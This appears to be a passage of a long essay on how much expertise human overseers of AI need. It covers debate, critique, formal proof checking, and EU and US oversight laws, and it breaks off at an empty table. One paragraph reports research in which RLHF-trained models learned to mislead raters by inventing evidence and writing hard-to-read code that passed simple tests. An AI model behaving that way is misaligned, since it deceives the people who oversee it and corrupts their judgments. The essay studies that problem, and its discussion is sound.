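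A track record helps an organization choose a system much more than it helps an overseer judge individual answers. If a system has been right 95 percent of the time, the overseer can expect about five of today's hundred answers to be wrong but can't tell which ones. The overseer must also decide whether today's cases resemble those the system was tested on, which can require the expertise they lack.

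### Putting a model between novices and experts

To find out whether a tool makes up for missing expertise, researchers need people without the expertise and some way of knowing the right answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this, now called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The AI model knows more than one group of people and less than another, as an early language model might have known more medicine than most patients but less than doctors. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a research program that works like this:

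1. Researchers choose a task that non-experts cannot do reliably or supervise without help.
2. The non-experts use the tool under test to get good answers out of the model. They may try repeatedly, but they can't consult an expert.
3. They stop when they believe, with good reason, that the answers are right.
4. Experts check the answers.
5. The researchers improve the tool and start again.

Researchers treat the experts' judgment as correct. If the experts accept the non-experts' answers, the tool has supplied what the non-experts lacked, and researchers can hope it will also work where no expert is available.

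Bowman and colleagues first tested a simple tool, a chat window in which people questioned an unreliable model. The tasks were exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read. People who chatted with the model did considerably better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. The researchers concluded that the method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

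The line between expert and non-expert is less clear when the non-expert knows something the expert doesn't. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who commission software by describing it in ordinary language. They can't reliably check what the AI builds, and often can't fully say what they want. The paper measures success by how close they come to the results of expert supervision. But a software engineer wouldn't know the user's wishes either, so the tool has to draw these out as well as make up for the user's ignorance of programming. Patients who use AI for medical advice are in a similar position, since they may know nothing about drug interactions but know which side effects they would tolerate.

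General scientific training and a search engine can do little to replace expertise in the right field. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field answered 65 percent correctly. Highly educated people from other fields answered only 34 percent correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 percent. The gap is probably smaller for everyday questions, because Rein and colleagues paid the question writers extra for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders could not.

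GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored 39 percent, which put it between the two groups. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored specialists on a selected part of the test. Once a model beats the experts, they can no longer mark its answers with confidence, and researchers need another source of correct answers. One popular solution is to ask judges questions about a text they cannot see. These judges stand in for novices, but they lack only information and may have all the necessary skill.

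### Debate and critique, step by step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having AI systems compete to expose each other's mistakes.

1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two copies of an AI model each argue for one of them.
3. They take turns, and each may attack what the other has said.
4. The judge picks the more convincing side.
5. If the developers are using the debate for training, the winning copy gets a reward.

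The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also relies on debate to narrow a large question to a small one. In K's case, the debaters might narrow the dispute over nitric oxide to whether the ultrasound showed pulmonary hypertension, which the judge could settle by reading the report. But if the debaters agreed about the ultrasound and disagreed about how much to trust a few small trials, a judge from another field would be unable to settle the dispute.

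Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can sometimes question the adviser. In many experiments, researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Critique is a simpler method than debate. One model produces an answer, the same model or another lists possible faults, and a person checks each one and decides what to do with the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. However, the critiques didn't express all of the models' relevant knowledge, so a summary could still be flawed when its critique listed no faults.

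McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested the method on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their AI critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they mainly lowered the false-override rate. That takes some expertise, because telling an invented bug from a real one requires being able to read code.

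### How well do people judge with this help?

Early results for debate were encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate and 60 percent without help. With weaker AI models as judges, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, which suggests that the debater with the true answer gained more from the extra skill.

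*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more subjects, including mathematics, programming and logic, but used only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned which answer the consultant argued for. Debate also beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had seen a text that the judge had not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results of that comparison were mixed.

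Human overseers can lack either information or expertise. A neonatologist who hasn't seen K's ultrasound report needs one fact, which a debater could supply, but an obstetrician ruling on neurosurgery needs more than facts. Debate produced its best results in the experiments with hidden stories, which resemble the neonatologist's situation more than the obstetrician's.

Later trials with people found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked participants with differing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. This is a harder test than Goldman's, because his novice has no opinion to give up. The researchers also had AI models play judges with various backgrounds and beliefs. After debates, these models were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with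 70.1 percent for the human judges.

Even if AI judges are better than people, an organization that lets them do the overseeing would still need someone to oversee them. A judge built from the same kind of model as the debaters may also share their mistakes, in which case its agreement with the winner is weak evidence that the winner is right.

An October 2026 trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what judges believed before each debate to avoid crediting debate with knowledge they already had. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. If debate had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least that large less than 3 percent of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

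Even in the successful result, the judges were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. If a hospital replaced the answers of a 90-percent-accurate system with verdicts of that quality, its patients would be much worse off. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often, so an organization could let overseers override only when they are highly confident and refer the other cases.

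*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that tested extra help against a tougher alternative, in which participants simply consulted a model that was right most of the time. The extra help brought no overall advantage in either study. For the second study, the researchers recruited more committed participants and let them search the web freely. After searching, these participants trusted the model's answers more, even when the answers were wrong.

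An overseer has to improve on the AI system alone, so the lack of an advantage matters more for oversight than better results than consultancy. The researchers found this improvement hard to achieve when the model was already accurate. Outperforming an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a lower standard, because no organization would buy such a system.

Oversight becomes harder as the system gets stronger relative to its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured this using games between AI models of different strengths, and expressed the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. A 400-point advantage means that the stronger side should win about ten times for every loss. At that gap, oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate, but at most 14 percent of the time in the other three games, one of which involved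 finding malicious code hidden in a program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes these results as showing that every method worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

### Answers that are convincing and wrong

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the answers they like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model can earn rewards by becoming more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

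After the training, people approved of the outputs more often, even though the outputs were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 points for the programs. Although the researchers had not asked for it, some models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and others wrote faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests that people tried.

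The evaluators had little time and might have caught more with an hour for each answer, but most overseers don't have an hour either. More generally, the same process could spoil a tool that works at first. If developers reward a critic whenever people agree with its critiques, it may learn to write complaints that sound right. Debate offers some protection because an opponent earns a reward for exposing a misleading argument, and Khan's more persuasive debaters did make judges more accurate. But that protection depends on the judge understanding the opponent's explanation of what is wrong.

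### Letting a computer follow the proof

In mathematics, a tool can take over much more of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, use them to state a theorem, and write a proof. A small program at Lean's core checks whether each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Lean played a major role in two separate projects on the equations of fluid flow that September.

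Unless its core program has a bug, Lean catches every logical gap and never rejects a valid formal proof. It therefore passes the break-even test no matter how good the AI is, which no human overseer could do. The person relying on it doesn't have to understand any step of the proof.

That person still has to know what the theorem means. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defines "prime" so that every odd number qualifies. The statement becomes trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines. Anyone who knows what a prime is could spot the mistake by reading the definition, but in advanced mathematics few people know the definitions that well.

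The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 show how much work Lean can save. The problem concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the determinant still mixes plus and minus signs, while the permanent uses only plus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can take shortcuts that additions and multiplications don't allow.

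Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs less than four hours apart. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines. No mathematician had worked through Anthropic's proof when the company published it, but because Lean had checked the steps, nobody needed to do so to know they were valid. 新智元 notes that Lean could not check whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper, whether it leaves out a condition, or whether a definition has changed along the way.

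Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the results cover every number system except those of "characteristic 2". In such a system 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, the permanent equals the determinant, and Valiant's claim about the permanent is false. A reader must therefore confirm that the formal theorem excludes only these systems, and must also check which constants the calculations may use. If the definition allowed only whole numbers, the theorem could be true and still prove less than Valiant conjectured.

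A complexity theorist could check all this without being able to find the proof, or even follow it. In Collins and Evans's terms, the job is closer to interactional than to contributory expertise. Having two proofs also helps, because someone could compare their Lean definitions, and any difference would show where to look for a mistake. Anthropic's proof gives a stronger bound, roughly exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for a table with *n* rows, compared with exp((log *n*)^(5/4)) for OpenAI's. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial.

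Experts were also needed to explain what the result was good for. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites two judgments that Lean can't help with. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the proofs went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, but that researchers still had to find out how widely the new tools apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP would need new methods.

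### The committee that checked the question

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. When OpenAI's AI system produced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, the company took the proof to a committee of Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee was very well matched to the subject. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Jaffe had co-written the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution.

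In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, committee members Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee did not spend its time checking the proof line by line. An earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues describes them comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

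The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. A reviewer who knew Lean but not physics would have seen a valid proof and approved it. The approval would have been right, but for inadequate reasons, and with another proof the same reviewer might have accepted a theorem about the wrong object.

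The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Proof checkers can't make that judgment because it requires knowledge of the field's history. OpenAI had approached the reviewers, so outsiders had some reason to ask about their independence, but it is reassuring that the reviewers were willing to publish two faults in the company's submission.

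Lean reduced the amount of expert work but made the remaining work more demanding. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages, which five people could not have checked thoroughly in a few weeks. With Lean, they needed to examine only the definitions and the theorem, but very few people were qualified to do that. The committee plans to recruit more experts and says it cannot promise to review every proof it receives. On November 25, it released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it.

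Even an expert in exactly the right field may now need AI to understand AI-written mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes reading OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the limits of approximate solutions that she had spent many years trying to prove. She complained that the paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". To find out what one component was for, she asked an AI model called Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. The proof has a Lean certificate, so a mistake in Astra's explanation couldn't make the theorem false, but it could mislead anyone who wanted to build on the ideas. OpenAI had released 372 results at once, and not all of them had such certificates.

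### Medicine and policy have no proof checker

A doctor who wanted a Lean proof that K needed nitric oxide would first have to define "needed" formally. The definition might require the drug to improve K's chance of survival by some minimum amount over the best alternative. But nobody can derive that chance from axioms. Any estimate of it depends on trials in other babies, on how closely K resembles them, and on facts about K's lungs that an ultrasound shows only partly.

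Software can still check some parts of the argument. It can confirm that K was born before 34 weeks, that the dose is within the permitted range, that the cited trials exist and that a quoted sentence appears in the ultrasound report. The quotation checker in Khan's experiment did the last of these. Such checks catch invented evidence, one of the tricks Wen's models learned, and free the overseer to think about what the evidence means. But they can't detect when a genuine quotation misrepresents the report as a whole.

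For everything else, the overseer has to wait for results, as Goldman's novice waits for the eclipse. Medicine gives some results quickly, but they are easy to misread. K improved soon after starting nitric oxide, perhaps because of the drug, but some babies would have improved anyway. Only a trial that compares many treated and untreated babies can show whether the drug works, and it shows the effect on the group, not on K. A drug may also raise a baby's oxygen level within hours without improving the child's health at age two, so a hospital that judged an AI system by oxygen levels could credit it for treatments that didn't improve later health.

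Policy advice is even harder to judge by track record. Suppose an AI system advises a government to start teaching children to read a year earlier. The effect on their adult earnings would take two decades to appear, and by then recessions, migration and other school reforms would have affected earnings too. People also disagree about whether earnings are the right measure. An astronomer can build up a record by predicting eclipses over a lifetime, but a government would have replaced the AI system many times before the first result arrived, so the record would be for a model that nobody used any longer.

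Developers could test a new system on old decisions whose results are known, such as school reforms from the 1990s. But those results may have been in the system's training data, so a correct answer might be recalled rather than predicted. They can use unpublished results instead, but they would need access to private data and someone who knows whether the old reforms resemble the one now being considered.

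How much expertise the overseer still needs therefore depends on what these tools leave them to judge. For K, software could verify the ultrasound report and the citations, and two AI debaters could set out the best case for and against treatment. The overseer would still have to decide whether the results of trials in somewhat older babies apply to this one. A general pediatrician who had worked in newborn intensive care could probably do that with the debaters' help, while a psychiatrist would mostly be choosing the debater who sounded more convincing.

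## What do current laws require of the people who oversee AI?

Lawmakers now require human oversight of many AI systems, but most have not settled what the overseer must know. The European Union's rules focus on the overseer's understanding of the AI system. American rules on AI in health insurance usually require a medical license, and sometimes expertise in the patient's condition, but little or no knowledge of the software.

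### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas where a system can be high-risk. Some duties apply to the organization that develops a system (the provider) and others to the organization that uses it (the deployer).

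Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
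- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as hospitals and employers, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the necessary support.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

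Requiring two people to confirm a match catches more false matches but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each person rejects 90 percent of false matches and, by mistake, 10 percent of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept a false match only 1 time in 100, so the catch rate rises from 90 to 99 percent. But both accept only 81 percent of true matches, so the false-override rate rises from 10 to 19 percent. This trade-off is worthwhile if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a suspect. The second confirmation helps only if it is made "separately", because a second person who simply agrees with the first adds nothing.

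EU or national lawmakers can waive the second confirmation for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate. These are the uses in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

### Which duties apply now?

As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties has taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The later date would probably apply to diagnostic software that EU law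 treats as a medical device.

The amendment moved the dates but did not change Article 14's list of abilities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the other main changes, including new bans, a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement work for the EU's AI Office. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the new bans have applied since December 2, 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so they do not affect the requirements for overseers.

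### Competence in what?

Article 26(2) does not define "competence". A hospital could take it to mean knowledge of medicine, knowledge of the AI system, or both.

The rest of the Act favors knowledge of the system. Most of Article 14's list concerns how the software behaves, and none of it mentions the subject it is used on. According to the Act's preamble, the necessary competence includes "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". Governance specialists whom IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, consulted for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also emphasized AI literacy, training and authority.

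But some items on the list are hard to carry out without knowing the subject. An engineer may know that a system misses 5 percent of brain bleeds and still be unable to tell whether it missed one on a particular scan. That engineer could sensibly watch for malfunctions across thousands of scans and stop the system if its error rate jumped, but reversing its answer for a particular patient requires a radiologist.

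The two can be reconciled if the "necessary" competence depends on the power a person holds. A deployer could then also divide the work, with an engineer monitoring the system and a doctor overriding single diagnoses. This interpretation is reasonable, but no court has enforced Article 26(2), and a hospital that preferred a cheaper interpretation could cite the preamble. Under either interpretation, the doctor would need some training on the system, so K's neonatologist would not qualify as an overseer on medical knowledge alone.

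### When a human review counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in those cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

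An organization cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as fully automated.

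"Competence" in the guidelines presumably means ability rather than legal power, because the guidelines list authority separately. They don't require a credential, so a bank could satisfy them with a loan officer who has no degree, as long as that person understands the application well enough to disagree with the score and sometimes does.

In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't stop the process from counting as automated if the score has in effect determined the outcome.

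### American laws on AI in insurance decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known American model. An insurer may use AI in utilization management, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

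SB 1120 took its rule that reviewers must have appropriate expertise from California's existing law on reviewers. The statute names no specialty, so in practice the insurer decides who is competent. California also requires insurers to periodically assess and revise their AI tools for accuracy, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

Other states have since passed their own versions. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) summarizes six laws from the spring of 2026, all of which bar insurers from relying on AI as the sole basis for denying care. The states differ on who must take responsibility for the denial. The table sorts the main rules by how closely that person's expertise must match the case.

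| Expertise required | Rule | Who must make or approve the decision |
|---|---|---|
| License or professional status | Georgia SB 544, from January 2027 | A licensed health care provider who has reviewed the AI's denial |
| License or professional status | Washington SB 5395 | A licensed or qualified health professional |
| License or professional status | Utah SB 319, from January 2027 | A health care professional using independent medical judgment |
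| License or professional status | Indiana HB 1271 | A health care professional who has reviewed the record, before the insurer pays a claim at a cheaper billing code |
| Relevant expertise | California SB 1120 | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues |
| Relevant expertise | Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with expertise appropriate to the service |
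| Relevant expertise | Medicaid private plans | An individual with appropriate expertise |
| Specialty match | Illinois | A "clinical peer" |

Illinois defines a clinical peer as someone in the same profession, and the same or a similar specialty, as the providers who typically manage the condition. Only the Illinois rule, among those in the table, would normally send K's case to a neonatologist. The looser rules don't necessarily lower the standard in their states, because insurers must also obey any older laws on reviewers, some of which require a specialty match whether or not software was involved.

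Several laws regulate the software or the reporting more than the reviewer. Alabama's SB 63 requires insurers to base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own medical history, and to certify every year that their tools don't rely on group data and don't discriminate. Maryland's HB 1563 requires quarterly reports on denials, including whether AI was involved. The Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated review system at any time, according to KFF.

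A ban on relying "solely" on AI is weak on its own. If software recommends a denial and a doctor approves it after a few seconds, the insurer can argue that it relied on both. Utah's law addresses this more directly by requiring a judgment separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it. This rule against automation bias is hard to enforce, because a doctor who reads the recommendation first may sincerely believe the opinion is their own.

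American rules therefore tend not to require knowledge of the AI system, while European rules tend not to require expertise in the judgments it makes. A neonatologist could approve a denial in Illinois without knowing that the insurer's software often fails to read scanned ultrasound reports. An EU hospital could assign someone to oversee its AI who knew about that fault but couldn't interpret an ultrasound report.

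Like Medicare Advantage's rule on reviewers, these laws apply mainly to denials, so an insurer can usually let software approve a request without human review. Utah has gone further outside insurance. Silverboard and colleagues describe a state pilot in which AI independently renews certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. In such programs, regulators check the system's results instead of assigning a qualified person to each decision.

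KFF expects ERISA to override the state laws on AI for self-insured employer plans. The Trump administration has urged Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws more generally, though its framework would leave states some of their usual consumer-protection powers.

### Medicare's guidance on algorithms

Medicare Advantage plans must follow federal rules. CMS's 2023 rule and 2024 guidance let plans use algorithms to help decide whether care is necessary, but not algorithms that ignore the patient's individual circumstances. For example, the guidance lets a plan use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but the plan may not end that care based on the prediction alone.

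The guidance restricts the evidence reviewers may rely on, but requires no more expertise of them than CMS already did in 2023. A plan must be able to justify a denial from the patient's own condition and records, regardless of what happened to similar patients. This makes it easier to detect afterwards when a reviewer has approved a denial without much thought, since an auditor can check whether the stated reasons refer to facts about the patient.

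### The WISeR pilot

In January 2026 CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It started with 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, skin substitutes for wounds and spinal injections for pain. A technology company reviews the requests in each state, in this order:

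1. The doctor asks for approval in advance. A doctor who prefers not to ask can treat the patient and send the bill, which the company then reviews before Medicare pays.
2. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's coverage criteria. Software may approve a request without human involvement.
3. Before the company refuses a request, a human clinician must review it.
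4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask for a peer-to-peer call.
5. The doctor can also treat the patient despite the refusal and bill Medicare. Medicare's regional claims contractor then denies the claim, and the usual appeals become available.

Formally, the regional contractor issues the final denial, but in practice the technology company makes the decision. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). It also found that the notice counted as a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress.

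CMS documents differ on the qualifications a reviewer needs. The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a clinician with "relevant clinical expertise" to review every refusal. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* mentions only an "appropriately licensed" clinician or clinical reviewer. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires that a doctor who requests a peer-to-peer call speak to someone with "specialty expertise for the condition under review", and that the call lead to a decision within 24 hours.

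The strictest standard therefore applies only after a refusal, as in several states' laws on appeals. CMS's example of a suitable expert is a board-certified orthopedic surgeon who reviews resubmitted requests for knee arthroscopy. A clinician from another field who knew enough about arthritic knees could presumably confirm the software's first refusal.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse care. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists several safeguards against wrongful refusals. CMS audits the companies' decisions, pays them only once per patient and service no matter how often the doctor resubmits the request, and takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds. The companies also pay for each new review, so a careless refusal can be expensive if the doctor keeps resubmitting.

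If the doctor gives up, the company keeps the payment. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the program, found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A company could make up for a 10 percent cut by refusing about 11 percent more requests, if none of the extra refusals were overturned. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the program, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

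### What has happened since the pilot began

The records EFF obtained show a chaotic start. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to reply within three. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approving every request would not have broken any rule about human review, because approvals don't require a clinician.

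CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson. The agency told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company, Zyter, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

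Patients and hospitals complained too. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), an Oklahoma rancher who had received regular spinal injections for years says he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and had to make the long drive again a month or so later. According to Senator Cantwell's office, Washington hospitals told their state association that refusals were often inconsistent with the clinical criteria and came without clear reasons. Hospitals have an interest in getting their requests approved, and the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

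None of these accounts gives the specialties of the clinicians who confirmed the refusals, so they can't show whether the expertise requirement works or whether the companies comply with it. In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot. Hanson reports that a Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed 46 to 50 in July, and that the law now funding the government expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance.

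### Does a duty to review change decisions?

The closest evidence on whether WISeR's human reviewers change decisions comes from Texas. The companies approved 62 percent of requests there initially and 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that AASM, the professional society for sleep medicine, cites from EFF's lawsuit. People therefore eventually approved 58 percent of the requests that were not approved at first (22 of every 38).

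Whether this reflects well on the reviewers depends on what "human review" means. If it means the check required before any refusal, clinicians rejected most of the software's negative recommendations, so they were clearly not approving them automatically. If it means a later review of resubmitted requests, a clinician had already confirmed all 38 refusals, and more than half were then reversed, though new documents from the doctors might explain some of those reversals. Either way, the figures don't show whether the 84 percent were the right patients to approve.

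Insurers have skipped individual review with or without AI. KFF describes a case in which the US Labor Department accused a large company that administers employer health plans of automatically denying claims in bulk, without assessing whether each patient had needed the care. The company's settlement created a fund to compensate patients. Requiring a person to review each claim makes such a practice illegal, but it can't guarantee that the person thinks about the case.

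The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is a poor test of whether they actually review its decisions. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 99 cases out of 100, and one who approved everything unread would agree in all 100. A regulator who saw only the agreement rates could hardly tell them apart. If the system were right 70 percent of the time, the perfect reviewer would agree in only 70 cases, and the difference would be obvious. Approval without review therefore becomes harder to detect from agreement rates as AI improves.

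*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways to check compliance with the EU's oversight duties, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hospital has named an overseer, trained them and shown them how to override the system. The bail judges would have passed such a check, although most of them did worse than the algorithm. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks, so a regulator could reasonably demand evidence that it does, but that evidence costs far more to collect.

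New reporting requirements in the United States won't measure how often clinicians overrule software that recommends denying care. Insurers in Washington must tell the insurance commissioner how many requests they denied with the help of AI, and insurers in Maryland must report whether software contributed to their denials. Neither figure includes cases in which the software recommended a denial and a clinician approved the care instead.

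## What should a rule on overseers' expertise say?

Laws that require "competent" overseers leave each hospital or employer to decide what competence means. A more useful rule would specify which judgments need an overseer from the same field, how overseers prove their ability, what each may do to an AI's judgment, who oversees AI in fields with few experts, and who checks the overseers. These choices affect one another. For example, a hospital can accept less expertise from overseers with less power, but it will soon run out of specialists if it requires an overseer from the same field for every judgment.

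### Which judgments need a match?

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton rejects the assumption that a person who disagrees with a machine is always right, and looks first at how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In its example, a dermatologist and a machine each judge moles correctly 90 percent of the time but make different mistakes. The firm suggests a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer, because a missed cancer can kill and a needless biopsy is a small inconvenience.

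Requiring a biopsy whenever either the dermatologist or the machine flags a mole would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, as the EU's two-person check on face matches does. If 50 of 1,000 moles were cancerous, and the dermatologist and the machine each independently misread 10 percent of the cancerous moles and 10 percent of the harmless ones, adding the machine would cut missed cancers from 5 to fewer than one on average but raise needless biopsies from 95 to about 180. Patients would depend less on the dermatologist's skill because the dermatologist could no longer cancel the machine's warnings.

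The firm describes five arrangements in all. The last column of the table adds the knowledge that each seems to require of the person.

| Arrangement | Example | When it suits | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
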